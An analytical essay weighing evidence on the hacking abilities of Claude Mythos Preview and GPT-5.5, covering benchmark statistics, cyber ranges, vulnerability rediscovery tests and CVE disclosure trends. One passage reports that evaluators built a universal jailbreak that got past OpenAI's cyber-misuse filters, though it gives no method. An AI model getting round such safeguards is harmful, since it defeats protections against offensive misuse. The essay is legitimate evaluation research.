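The last row could describe either GPT-5.5 or its security version, GPT-5.5-Cyber. The institute calls the model GPT-5.5 in its text, but The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* describes the accompanying chart as showing GPT-5.5-Cyber.

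Willison and Schneier were right that anyone could use GPT-5.5, but OpenAI had put strict filters on its hacking skills. However, The Decoder reports that the institute's researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, which worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version.

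### Why the published scores differ

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 each have two published scores on the expert tasks. Comparing Mythos Preview's 73 percent with GPT-5.5's 71.4 percent makes Anthropic's model look ahead, but GPT-5.5 scored higher in the 30 April report alone.

In both cases the two scores differ by very few attempts. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 also gives the institute's pass@5 results, the share of expert tasks that a model solved at least once in five attempts. GPT-5.5 solved 90.5 percent (plus or minus 12.9) and GPT-5.4 solved 71.4 percent (plus or minus 19.8). These percentages and margins exactly match 95 percent confidence intervals for 21 tasks, or 105 attempts at five per task.

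If the institute used 21 expert tasks throughout, Mythos Preview's two scores correspond to 77 and 72 successes in 105 attempts, and GPT-5.5's to 70 and 75. Each model's result therefore changed by five successes, more than GPT-5.5's lead of three on 30 April.

The institute's margins of 8.0 and 8.7 points are probably standard errors, since they are about half as wide as OpenAI's margin of 15.9 points for GPT-5.5's single-attempt score. If so, a 95 percent interval would extend about 16 points either side of each score. The two models attempted the same tasks, so the uncertainty in the difference between them is probably smaller than one would calculate from these margins alone, but a difference of 2.8 points is still very small.

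It is unclear why Mythos Preview's score changed from 73 to 68.6 percent. The token limit is probably not the cause, because the institute allowed 50 million tokens per attempt both in its first report and when it tested GPT-5.5. It may have repeated some runs or changed the tasks, since the set does vary. The Decoder counts 95 tasks in the April suite, while AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, uses 70 tasks from a suite of 96, only eight of them expert-level. GPT-5.5's score may have changed simply because OpenAI's card describes tests of checkpoints from before the release.

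### Six successes against three

Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. The 95 percent confidence interval is 26 to 88 percent for a model that succeeds in six of ten attempts, and 7 to 65 percent for one that succeeds in three.

If the newer Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equally good at The Last Ones and succeeded in nine of their twenty combined attempts, one of the two would still get at least six of the nine successes about 37 percent of the time by chance. GPT-5.5's results show how easily such counts change, as it went from one success in ten to two and then three within about three weeks.

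The result still favours Mythos Preview. If we assume beforehand that every success rate from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely for both models, the result implies about a 90 percent chance that Mythos Preview's rate is higher. The institute would need roughly forty attempts per model to reliably detect a difference between success rates of 60 and 30 percent.

The Cooling Tower results strengthen the case for Mythos Preview, because Epoch AI reports that every other model failed all ten attempts there. Across both ranges, Mythos Preview succeeded in 9 of 20 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 20. If the two models were equally good on each range, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 7 percent of the time. This is suggestive but does not meet the usual 5 percent standard, and the calculation assumes that the attempts were independent.

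The 30 April result, by contrast, gave no evidence of a difference between the two models. One succeeded three times and the other twice, which is the most even split possible for five successes.

Models given the same token limit can also cost different amounts to run. The institute allowed up to 100 million tokens per run on its ranges, and it estimates that a run of that length cost about $85 with Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview's tokens cost five times as much, so a comparable run would cost about $425. An attacker with a fixed budget could afford more attempts with a cheaper model, and might prefer it even if it succeeded half as often.

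### Epoch's two explanations for the tie

Epoch AI argues that people who saw no difference between the models were often comparing GPT-5.5 with the early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to it. The institute's account supports this. It wrote on 13 May that its new results came from a newer checkpoint than any in its previous reports, so its 30 April comparison must have used the early one. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026), a study led by the institute's researchers, also describes two checkpoints and identifies the newer as the one that completed both ranges.

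It is harder to establish from the ranges how much better the newer version was. The newer version succeeded six times on The Last Ones, up from three, and three times on Cooling Tower, up from none. It beat GPT-5.5 by the same margins, so the evidence that it improved is no stronger than the evidence that it was better than GPT-5.5.

Epoch's other explanation is that many of the early tests were close to saturated. The institute's easier tasks certainly were. GPT-5.5 solved 99 percent of the practitioner-level tasks, which are a step below expert, and The Decoder reports that every leading model had fully solved the basic ones by February.

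This explanation is less convincing for the expert tasks, where the use of the early version is the better one. GPT-5.5 solved 19 of the 21 expert tasks at least once in five attempts, which left few new tasks for a better model to solve. But both models failed about 30 percent of individual attempts, so a clearly more reliable model could have scored well above them.

One result fits neither explanation. CyScenarioBench, from the security company Irregular, consists of 11 long attack scenarios resembling cyber ranges. OpenAI's card reports an average success rate of 26 percent for GPT-5.5, up from 9 percent for GPT-5.4. Mythos Preview scored 29.2 percent, according to figures Anthropic published in June, and Irregular confirmed to Epoch AI that the companies' numbers were comparable. Both scores are far below the maximum. Anthropic also published its figure two months after partners received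 the April version, so the early checkpoint is an unlikely cause of the near-tie. The results show no sign of a large difference between the models, though a test with only 11 scenarios could easily miss a moderate one.

GPT-5.5 may therefore have been nearly as good as Mythos Preview at working its way through a poorly defended network, even though it was much worse at the hardest steps of exploit development in ExploitBench. OpenAI found a similar weakness when it had GPT-5.5 search widely used, well-defended software, including browsers, for several days at a time. The model found credible memory flaws and in some cases gained partial control of a program, but it never produced a complete working exploit on its own. OpenAI thought the main obstacle was judging which leads deserved more work and how to turn a crash into something an attacker could control. Mythos Preview had produced a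 complete exploit for FreeBSD without help. The targets were different, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but like the benchmarks, they suggest that GPT-5.5 was behind in exploit development.

Even if Epoch is right about the tie, Anthropic's estimated head start of at least six months looks too long. The two models were about three and a half months of progress apart on the Cyber-ECI.

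### Measuring skill in hours of human work

The institute's May report was mainly about how fast models' hacking skills were improving. The institute measures this with a time horizon, the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability. A task's length is the time a human expert would need to complete it. The institute timed experts on over a third of its capture-the-flag tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. It then used each model's successes and failures to estimate its time horizon at 80 percent reliability. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, the estimate was 16 minutes.

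For this measure, the institute allows each model only 2.5 million tokens per task, a fortieth of the limit on its ranges. It does so partly to keep results comparable over time and partly because the best models would otherwise succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. The cap makes every model look less capable than it is, especially the newest ones. McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models they studied on capture-the-flag tasks were still improving as they approached 50 million tokens. They also found that newer models improved most in how many hard tasks they could solve, and hard tasks often take a large token budget.

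In November 2025 the institute estimated that time horizons were doubling every 8 months, or increasing about 2.8-fold in a year. By February 2026 it had revised its estimate to 4.7 months, or nearly a sixfold increase in a year. When any single model was left out, the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by a wide margin. At one doubling every 4.7 months, it would take about 23 months to get from 16 minutes to eight hours, but about seven months after Sonnet 4.5 came out, Mythos Preview completed all six of the institute's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. Starting from Sonnet 4.5 exaggerates the jump, because it was not the best model at hacking when it came out, but the institute's comparison with the best models also puts both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 far above the trend line.

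Nobody can say how far above the trend the two models were. To find the length at which a model becomes unreliable, the institute needs tasks that the model fails, and its longest task takes an expert 12 hours. GPT-5.5 completed five of the six longest tasks every time under the cap, and the sixth every time without it. Epoch's point about saturation is correct here. The time horizons show that both models were very good, but not which was better. Even the claim that the models exceeded the trend depends on those six tasks, for which the institute has only a few human timings.

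Other measurements suggest rapid progress but don't show whether these two models broke the trend. Using similar data on software engineering from METR, a research nonprofit, the institute calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and 4 months with it, though adding one model could hardly have changed the figure much. Lyptus Research tested hacking tasks with ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The best models in that study, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, came out before Mythos Preview.

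Government testers also had different impressions of GPT-5.5. OpenAI's system card reports that experts working with CAISI saw only a marginal improvement over GPT-5.3-Codex when they tried the model themselves. In July, AISI still counted GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview among the largest jumps in hacking ability it had observed.

### A network without defenders

The Last Ones simulates about 20 computers in four connected parts of a company's network. The model starts inside the network without any passwords, so the test doesn't cover breaking in. As on the institute's other ranges, nobody defends the network, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms.

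The institute therefore limited its conclusion to small, weakly defended company networks where an attacker already has access. The early failures on Cooling Tower also provide little evidence about industrial systems, because both models got stuck on ordinary computers before they reached the industrial controls.

Active defenders can greatly reduce how often AI attackers succeed. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), AI attackers succeeded between 41 and 100 percent of the time on undefended simulated networks, and between 0 and 55 percent of the time after the researchers added AI defenders. In a military scenario with 15 computers, a defender based on Opus 4.6 prevented the attacker from taking any of them. The strongest attacker was also Opus 4.6, so Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5 might have done better. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends that tests of hacking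 ability include active defenders.

Some tests indicate how well GPT-5.5 avoids detection. Irregular found that it succeeded in 98 percent of attempts at simulated network attacks but only 54 percent of attempts at evasion tasks. One of OpenAI's ranges temporarily locks the model out if it triggers too many defences at once. GPT-5.5 completed that range at least once in 16 attempts, while GPT-5.4 never did. Mythos Preview would have to take the same tests before anyone could compare how well the two models avoid detection, and the institute's ranges still had no defenders in July.

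## Whether other models find the same flaws

The exploit benchmarks and cyber ranges cannot show whether Mythos Preview finds more flaws than other models for the same money, a question Epoch AI left open. Several people have compared how well models find flaws, but their results depend heavily on how much code each model saw and whether anyone told it where to look.

### Recognising a flaw in one function

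AISLE, which supplied much of the sceptics' evidence, sells AI tools that find and fix vulnerabilities. Its founder, Stanislav Fort, gave eight small, cheap models, most of them open-weight, the code containing two of Anthropic's showcase flaws. He reports in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that all eight recognised the FreeBSD buffer overflow. The smallest model uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens.

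Each model saw a single function and answered in one reply, without tools. Fort also told the models that the function handled network data whose length the sender controlled. The OpenBSD flaw was harder, even though the prompts often included hints. GPT-OSS-120b explained it fully, and Kimi K2 explained most of it. The other six models missed essential parts, and one of them called the code robust.

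A reader then pointed out that one of the models still reported the FreeBSD flaw in the fixed code. Fort tested six models three times each on both versions of the function. The models found the flaw in all 18 attempts on the vulnerable version, but also reported a flaw in 12 of 18 attempts on the fixed version. Only GPT-OSS-120b was correct in every attempt.

Recognising a flaw in a selected passage is much easier than finding it in a whole program, because whoever selected the passage has already done most of the search. A commenter under *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared judging a selected passage to telling a needle from a single straw. False alarms also matter far more in a whole program. Suppose 10 of a program's 10,000 functions contain a flaw. A model that flags all 10, but also two thirds of the sound functions, produces 6,660 false alarms.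 The rate would probably be lower for ordinary code, which looks less like vulnerable code than a recently fixed function does. But even a rate of 1 percent would mean about ten false alarms for every real flaw.

Fort acknowledges the problem and calls the results an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan. He also says that Mythos Preview is almost certainly very capable. Schneier cited the test as showing that a smaller model was just as good, which is more than this evidence supports.

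### Cheap models on a whole kernel

AISLE's second experiment scanned every file in a codebase instead of selected passages. Fort's *System Over Model* describes the simple scanner it used, which sends each file to a cheap model. The model writes a briefing on the file, looks for flaws, and then reviews its own findings several times. AISLE ran the scanner over the entire FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines, using GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest model at the time. That run, a scan of OpenBSD, and all the side experiments cost less than $100 in total.

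Hundreds of reports passed the model's own review. AISLE checked the 30 to 40 that ranked highest and found several real bugs. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one, and FreeBSD was still assessing another, a memory flaw about 26 years old. Fort does not say how many of the checked reports were wrong, so the experiment's false-alarm rate is unknown.

The scanner shows that a very cheap model can find new flaws in a large, old program without being told where they are. It is unclear how it compares with Mythos Preview, because nobody ran both on the same files with the same budget. Fort also expects it to miss many of the more complex flaws that AISLE's commercial system finds.

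AISLE also tried the scanner on the 1,653-line file that contained the FreeBSD showcase flaw. Six models, from small open-weight ones to GPT-5.4, found the flaw in 13 of 18 attempts. On the fixed file, they reported it in only 1 of 18 attempts, far fewer than the 12 in 18, which suggests that repeated review removes many false alarms. But Fort counted only reports of that particular flaw, so any other false alarms about the same file did not count against the models.

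### Rediscovering what Mythos Preview found

David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, tested three models on six flaws in OpenBSD, FreeBSD, Linux and FFmpeg. Anthropic had publicly credited some of the flaws to Mythos Preview, and David and Gervais inferred with high confidence that it had found the rest. They gave each model the file or files containing the flaw, between 518 and 4,461 lines of code, but no description of the flaw. All three models used the same scaffold, had the same time and token limits, and got three attempts at each flaw.

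| Model, as named by David and Gervais | Found the assigned flaw | Reports submitted | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5 of 18 attempts | 16 | $60.87 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1 of 18 | 16 | $88.08 |
| Kimi K2 | 0 of 18 | 21 | $3.50 |

Of the six flaws, GPT-5.5 found the FreeBSD flaw every time and one FFmpeg flaw in two of three attempts. It also came across a third flaw while working on a different task in the same file. No model found the OpenBSD or Linux flaws.

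The Claude result is probably mislabelled. David and Gervais list the model's identifier as claude-opus-4-20250514, which belongs to Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. The test therefore probably didn't include Opus 4.7, which would leave GPT-5.5 as the only recent model in it.

Kimi K2's results show how much the selection of code matters. In AISLE's first test, it recognised the FreeBSD flaw every time it was shown the vulnerable function. When David and Gervais gave it the surrounding files, it missed the flaw in all three attempts and kept suggesting other problems nearby. They say the models usually failed this way, by settling too early on something that looked plausible.

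Three attempts are too few to show that a model cannot find a flaw. A model with a 30 percent chance per attempt would fail all three about a third of the time. Anthropic searched OpenBSD about a thousand times for just under $20,000, which would have paid for nearly 6,000 of these GPT-5.5 attempts. The test also included no code without flaws, so it cannot measure the false-alarm rate. It counted any report that did not match the assigned flaw as a miss, even if the report described a different real bug.

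The "Will It Mythos?" test by the developer swelljoe used nine flaws from Anthropic's public ledger, all believed to be too recent for the models to have memorised. Each model got one run per flaw and was told which file to examine. It could read the rest of the code but got no other hints. The best score was four out of nine. GPT-5.5, MiMo and Google's open-weight Gemma 4 achieved this without false reports, though Gemma 4 had extra attempts because the software running it kept crashing. GPT-5.5 Pro found two of four flaws before using up its $100 budget.

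Several models could identify all nine flaws when swelljoe pointed them at the problem and told them what to look for. Without that help, even the best missed more than half. A score of four out of nine in single runs could reflect a true success rate anywhere from about 14 to 79 percent, so the ranking of the models means little. The models also had internet access and could have looked up the answers, though swelljoe saw no sign that they did.

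Neither test included Mythos Preview. Both used only flaws that it had already found, so it would get a perfect score by definition, however many runs it had originally needed. A test using only flaws that other tools had found and Mythos Preview had missed, such as some in curl, would be just as unfair to Mythos Preview.

### What Mythos Preview found in curl

The data-transfer tool curl is part of phones, cars, games consoles and servers. Its lead developer, Stenberg, writes that AI tools from AISLE, Zeropath and OpenAI had already examined the code before Mythos Preview did. Their findings led to 200 to 300 bug fixes over eight to ten months, and probably a dozen or more of those bugs were vulnerabilities that received CVEs.

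Stenberg was offered access to Mythos Preview, but after weeks of delay he accepted when someone who already had access offered to scan curl for him. He received the report on 6 May. The scan covered curl's whole main codebase, 178,000 lines, and used a list of the project's past vulnerabilities to look for similar ones. Stenberg doesn't say how much the scan cost.

The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, curl's security team accepted one and rated it low-severity. Three were false positives, because they described shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentioned. The team considered the fifth "just a bug", a real mistake that did not endanger security. The report also described about twenty ordinary bugs, with hardly any false positives.

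Epoch AI counts one vulnerability and four false positives. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, an analysis for the security company VulnCheck, counts one vulnerability, one bug and three false positives. Garrity's count is correct and matches Stenberg's own.

Epoch inferred that earlier AI tools had apparently already found everything in curl that Mythos Preview could have found. The hundreds of earlier fixes show that those tools were good. But as Stenberg points out, those fixes also made the comparison unequal, because the first tools had many more easy bugs to find.

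But there was still a lot left to find. Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, reported that twelve confirmed vulnerabilities were already waiting for the next release, a record for the project. That was in late May, before Epoch published its essay. By November, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities during the year, according to Stenberg's *Actual curl rewrites in rust*. The main results from AISLE and Anthropic were:

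| Date in 2026 | Search | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May | Mythos Preview | 1 low-severity vulnerability |
| June | AISLE | 6 CVEs |
| August | Mythos and OpenAI's Codex Security | nothing further |
| Late August | AISLE | 29 reports, 6 of which became CVEs |
| September | Anthropic's OSS Scanner | 1 high-severity vulnerability |
| October | AISLE | 18 CVEs |
| November | Anthropic's OSS Scanner | 45 reports, 5 confirmed as low-severity vulnerabilities |

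The June batch included the oldest flaw ever reported in curl, according to AISLE (2026). It was therefore almost certainly in the code that Mythos Preview had scanned in May. Anthropic's scanner found the high-severity flaw, which was the first of that severity that curl had published since October 2023. Under rare conditions, it could let a malicious server run code on a user's machine. Stenberg (2026) writes in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that the project brought its October release forward because of it. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, which also reports the November results, Stenberg writes that he does not think Anthropic has officially said which model the scanner uses.

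Mythos Preview may have found only one vulnerability in curl in May because it was no better than earlier tools at searching this kind of code, or because one scan was not enough. In the comments on the LessWrong post *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated? Yes and no*, Fort said that Mythos had missed six flaws that AISLE found afterwards. Someone replied that AISLE had been scanning curl for months, while Mythos had essentially scanned it once.

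The August results weaken that reply. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) quotes Stenberg as writing on 24 August that Mythos "says it can't find any more". AISLE then filed its 29 reports, and within days curl's maintainers had accepted six as vulnerabilities, all low-severity. According to AISLE, only one of the 29 was a false positive. Stenberg had published the Mythos result before AISLE filed, so AISLE could not have chosen the comparison after seeing both outcomes.

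AISLE's success still does not show that a different model was better. Stenberg credits AISLE's skilled staff as well as its tools, and Fort says that AISLE has used many models, including Anthropic's. The published accounts do not give the cost of either search. The curl case supports Epoch's view that AI tools were already good at finding flaws before Mythos Preview. But a single scan cannot show what a longer search would have found, so the case is not evidence that the earlier tools had found everything Mythos Preview could find.

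### Crash rates and web applications

Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic's internal OSS-Fuzz test, in which models try to crash open-source software, may be the closest thing to an unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws. The system card for Mythos 5 gives crash rates of 80 percent for Mythos 5, 76.7 percent for Mythos Preview and 61.5 percent for Opus 4.8. Anthropic must have changed the test or how it counts crashes since April, when Mythos Preview caused a crash at fewer than one in ten entry points.

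Mythos Preview failed to produce a crash in 23.3 percent of attempts, about two fifths less often than Opus 4.8, which failed in 38.5 percent. This is a clear advantage per attempt, but it could disappear on a fixed budget. If attempts were independent, two by Opus 4.8 would produce at least one crash about 85 percent of the time, compared with 76.7 percent for one attempt by Mythos Preview. In practice the second attempt would help less, because some targets are hard every time. Crashes also include many minor bugs.

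The test covers only Anthropic's models, so it cannot show whether GPT-5.5 was as good. Anthropic later reported that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on the test, as it did on the exploit benchmarks.

XBOW, which sells AI-driven penetration testing, compared Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 on vulnerable versions of real web applications. According to XBOW's *Mythos for Offensive Security*, a model passes only if it exploits the vulnerability within 80 actions, such as running a short program or one of XBOW's attack tools. This keeps false alarms out of the score, but a model can find a flaw and still fail.

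XBOW reports that Mythos Preview missed 42 percent fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6, and 55 percent fewer when both models could read the website's source code. XBOW concluded that Mythos Preview was even better at reading code than at writing it. In June, XBOW reported that GPT-5.5 had missed 44 percent fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6. If XBOW used the same applications both times, Mythos Preview missed 58 vulnerabilities and GPT-5.5 missed 56 for every 100 that Opus 4.6 missed.

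XBOW's test also accounted for cost, so it is the most direct evidence on Epoch's open question. SecurityWeek reports that on a fixed budget, Mythos Preview was better than Opus 4.6 at finding web vulnerabilities but worse than GPT-5.5. XBOW viewed Mythos Preview more favourably overall, calling it extremely powerful for examining source code and strong at finding flaws in native code, which runs directly on the processor. Most of the flaws Anthropic showcased were in native code. GPT-5.5's advantage on web applications may therefore not extend to operating systems and browsers.

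### A fixed-budget experiment

Researchers could settle this by giving Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and a good open-weight model the same 20 complete programs. The set should include both heavily examined programs like curl and programs that few people have checked. The models should have no internet access, no hints about which files to read and no record of later fixes.

Each model would get $10,000 per program. The limit should be in dollars because an equal number of tokens would favour the more expensive model. The experiment would cost $800,000, less than 1 percent of the credits Anthropic committed to Glasswing. Researchers could run it twice, once with the same harness for every model and once with the best harness available for each. If the models ranked differently in the two runs, AISLE would be right that the surrounding system matters a great deal.

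Experts would then check the reports without knowing which model wrote them, merge duplicates, and send the flaws they judged real to the programs' maintainers for a final decision. The experts' time should count towards the cost. If an expert costs $100 an hour and needs two hours per report, 100 false alarms add $20,000, twice the model's budget for each program. A cheaper model that found just as many flaws could therefore cost more overall if it raised more false alarms.

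The comparison between two models would depend on the flaws that only one of them found. If 100 such flaws split 60 to 40, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 6 percent of the time. For a 65 to 35 split, the figure would be less than 1 percent. Flaws in the same program are not fully independent, so the researchers would need more flaws than these figures suggest.

The number of flaws that both models found would help to estimate how many were left. If one model found 40 flaws and the other found 30, with 20 in common, the program would contain roughly 40 × 30 / 20 = 60 findable flaws, and the two models would have found 50 of them. The true total is probably higher, because flaws that are easy for one model to find tend to be easy for another. But the estimate would directly test whether the earlier tools had found nearly everything, which a count from a single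 scan cannot do.

The researchers should also record how many confirmed flaws each model has found after $100, $1,000 and $10,000 of spending. GPT-5.5 might lead at first and fall behind later if Mythos Preview's advantage lies in flaws that take a long search to find. The researchers would also need access to the models without the filters that block security work, as CAISI had when it reran ExploitBench.

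## What the rise in reported vulnerabilities shows

Epoch AI had no fixed-budget experiment, so it used the public register of vulnerabilities. It counted the CVEs rated high or critical that 21 large technology companies and open-source projects published each month. The count was 142 percent above its 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262 percent above it in May.

The rise continued after the June essay. Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026) counted around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before Anthropic's announcement. In a later update, Epoch AI (2026) raised that earlier record from roughly 440 to roughly 490, because issuers keep rating and amending CVEs after publishing them. The update put June at around 1,550 and July at around 2,500, which is about five times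 the revised record.

Epoch AI limited the count to 21 organisations to avoid unreliable submissions. They include Microsoft, Google and Apple, which had Mythos Preview from the start, but also Oracle, Adobe and Intel, which were not launch partners. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), a database last updated on 5 December, also gives monthly totals for everyone who issues CVEs:

| Month | High and critical CVEs | All CVEs |
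|---|---|---|
| 2025, monthly average | 1,634 | 3,983 |
| March 2026 | 2,926 | 5,923 |
| April 2026 | 2,561 | 5,649 |
| May 2026 | 3,247 | 6,824 |
| July 2026 | 5,421 | 9,756 |
| September 2026 | 7,748 | 14,922 |
| November 2026 | 7,995 | 17,223 |

Across all issuers, the number of high and critical CVEs was 57 percent above the 2025 average in April and 99 percent above it in May. The early rise was therefore much steeper among the 21 organisations than across all issuers, but the number from other issuers later rose steeply too.

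The rise has been much larger than FIRST, an association of security response teams, forecast. Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026) reported in February that FIRST predicted about 59,000 CVEs for the year, with a 90 percent interval from 30,012 to 117,673. The count passed 100,000 on 13 November, according to Hendrix and Faler's *Bugmageddon?* (2026). If December continues at November's pace, the year will end at about 124,000, above the top of FIRST's interval.

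Some of the growth in the full register comes from a campaign to add older flaws from GitHub's advisories. In *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, jgamblin (2026) warned that volumes could fall if that campaign ended. Epoch's narrower list avoids much of this problem because it includes GitHub's entries only for flaws in GitHub's own products.

### From a found flaw to a CVE

A CVE entry appears when a flaw becomes public, which may be months after someone found it. The finder usually tells the software's maker first and allows it a fixed period, often 90 days, to prepare a fix. Either of them can then ask an authorised issuer for a CVE number. Large companies such as Microsoft and Cisco issue their own. The issuer reserves a number and publishes the entry later, usually with the fix.

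With a 90-day deadline, a flaw reported on 7 April could stay secret until 6 July. Microsoft publishes most of its fixes once a month and Oracle once a quarter, so flaws found at a steady rate would still reach the register in bursts. Flaws can also stay secret for longer, and in June VulnCheck noted that ten of Anthropic's findings had passed the company's 90-day deadline without becoming public. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to open-source projects and knew of patches for only 629.

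Anthropic also loosened the confidentiality agreements covering Glasswing partners in May, while reported vulnerabilities were rising, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*. Tech Brew said this could lead to a wave of disclosures. Some of the increase after May may therefore be flaws that partners had already found.

One CVE also doesn't always mean one flaw. Sonatype's *The AI Vulnerability Storm* lists only three credited CVEs for the 271 flaws that Mythos Preview identified in Firefox. In August, Cisco put several flaws under a single CVE, according to the security company Greenbone. In 2024, by contrast, the Linux project began issuing its own CVEs and assigned them to thousands of routine bug fixes. Some flaws never get a CVE. JPMorganChase was a launch partner but published no CVEs between January 2024 and September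 2026, so these counts omit anything Mythos Preview found in the bank's own systems.

### More searching as well as a better model

Epoch AI did not read its graph as proof of a leap, because spending probably rose too. The number of flaws that companies disclose depends on three things:

flaws disclosed = spending on the search × flaws found per dollar × share disclosed

The graph shows only the number of vulnerabilities reported, which is the product of the organisations' spending on searching, the flaws they found per dollar, and the share they disclosed. May's count was about 3.6 times the baseline. If the share disclosed stayed the same and spending rose fivefold, the organisations found about 28 percent fewer flaws per dollar than before. If neither changed, they found about 3.6 times as many per dollar.

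On 7 May, OpenAI launched Daybreak, which, like Glasswing, is a programme for trusted partners. Microsoft's bug-hunting system MDASH also began that month, according to The Next Web. In its later update, Epoch AI wrote that AI had almost certainly made flaws easier to find, but that greater interest in finding them might explain part of the spike.

The increase also began too early for Mythos Preview to explain all of it. Poleg charts twenty companies separately in *Critical and high severity cybersecurity vulnerabilities from major vendors* and finds a rise already under way in February. SecurityBrief US reported that Mozilla published 164 percent more CVEs in the first quarter and that FIRST attributed the increase to AI-assisted tools. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) dates the partners' access to late March. Anthropic said at the launch that many partners had already been using the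 model for several weeks, which could explain a rise in March but probably not one in February.

### Firms with access and firms without

The economist Thomas Mosk compared the Glasswing firms with firms that could not use the model, which Epoch's graph did not do. His treated group is the twelve launch partners and IBM. His main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms barred from all its models. He used a method called difference-in-differences, comparing how much each group's disclosures changed between the six months before the launch and the six months after it (October 2025 to September 2026 in total). If disclosures would otherwise have grown at the same rate in both groups, any extra growth among the Glasswing firms is the effect of access.

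As a formula, the comparison is:

log(1 + N_it) = α_i + δ_t + β·G_it + ε_it

N_it is the number of vulnerabilities that firm i published in month t. α_i accounts for some firms always publishing more than others, and δ_t accounts for changes that affect every firm in the same month. G_it is 1 for a Glasswing firm from the month it officially got access, and 0 otherwise. ε_it is the unexplained remainder. Using the logarithm means comparing firms by proportional growth, which makes sense when some are far larger than others, and adding 1 keeps months without any vulnerabilities in the data.

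Mosk estimates β, the effect of access, at 0.784. Since e^0.784 is about 2.19, firms with access published roughly 120 percent more vulnerabilities, or about 36 more per firm each month, than they would have if their counts had grown like those of the Chinese firms. A test designed for small numbers of treated firms gives a p-value of 0.002, so chance differences among the thirteen firms are unlikely to explain the increase.

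The Glasswing firms' raw counts rose even more, from an average of 29 vulnerabilities a month per firm to 116, about four times as many. The Chinese firms' combined total rose 23 percent, from 157 to 193. The main estimate is lower because it gives every firm equal weight, and the largest firms had some of the largest increases. Using a method based on the counts themselves, Mosk estimated that the Glasswing firms' disclosures roughly tripled relative to those of the Chinese firms.

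These are the monthly averages for some of the firms in the study:

| Firm | Launch partner? | January 2024 to March 2026 | April and May 2026 | June to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | yes | 70.0 | 267.0 | 671.0 |
| Microsoft | yes | 99.6 | 177.5 | 592.2 |
| Apple | yes | 56.3 | 59.0 | 128.8 |
| Linux Foundation | yes | 8.9 | 13.0 | 9.5 |
| Oracle | no | 27.9 | 67.0 | 718.5 |
| Adobe | no | 64.1 | 52.5 | 143.8 |
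| Intel | no | 25.5 | 13.0 | 17.8 |
| Tenda (China) | no | 41.5 | 49.0 | 29.8 |
| Huawei (China) | no | 18.6 | 16.0 | 12.0 |

Google and Microsoft published about two thirds of the Glasswing firms' vulnerabilities from June to September. The main result does not depend on either company, since disclosures still doubled when Mosk left out Google.

Oracle's increase is harder to explain, because it was not a launch partner but by the summer was publishing more vulnerabilities than any Glasswing firm. It may have joined in June, when Anthropic added about 150 organisations without naming them, or it may have used other models. If Oracle never had Mythos Preview, its increase shows that a company could disclose far more flaws without it.

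Reports of serious vulnerabilities also rose, so the increase did not come mainly from trivial ones. High-impact vulnerabilities, those with potential damage above the median for all CVEs, rose by about 150 percent. Flaws that an attacker could exploit over a network without an account roughly doubled. So did complex weaknesses that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks.

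The entries are also unlikely to be a mass release of old reports. The median time between reserving an identifier and publishing the entry fell from 75 days to 22, and the number of entries that had waited longer than three months barely changed relative to the Chinese firms. This does not prove that the flaws were found recently, because a company can delay reserving an identifier until its fix is ready.

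### How well the comparison holds up

For Glasswing, Anthropic chose large American companies whose software much of the world depends on, and these companies might have been about to search harder for flaws anyway. Mosk checked earlier data for signs of this. He found no statistically clear divergence between the two groups in the months before access, and no effect when he reran the analysis as if the launch had happened in April 2025. Access still roughly doubled the Glasswing firms' disclosures after he allowed for a steady upward trend specific to them. These checks make a gradual drift an unlikely explanation, but they cannot rule out that the firms suddenly decided to search harder in April.

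Five Chinese firms, Tenda, TOTOLINK, Huawei, TP-Link and Foxit, account for about two thirds of the Chinese group's vulnerabilities, and most of the others rarely publish any. When Mosk kept only the 27 best-known Chinese technology firms, the estimated increase fell from about 120 percent to about 90 percent. Adding Russian firms did not change the estimate, because the nine in the sample had only ten vulnerabilities.

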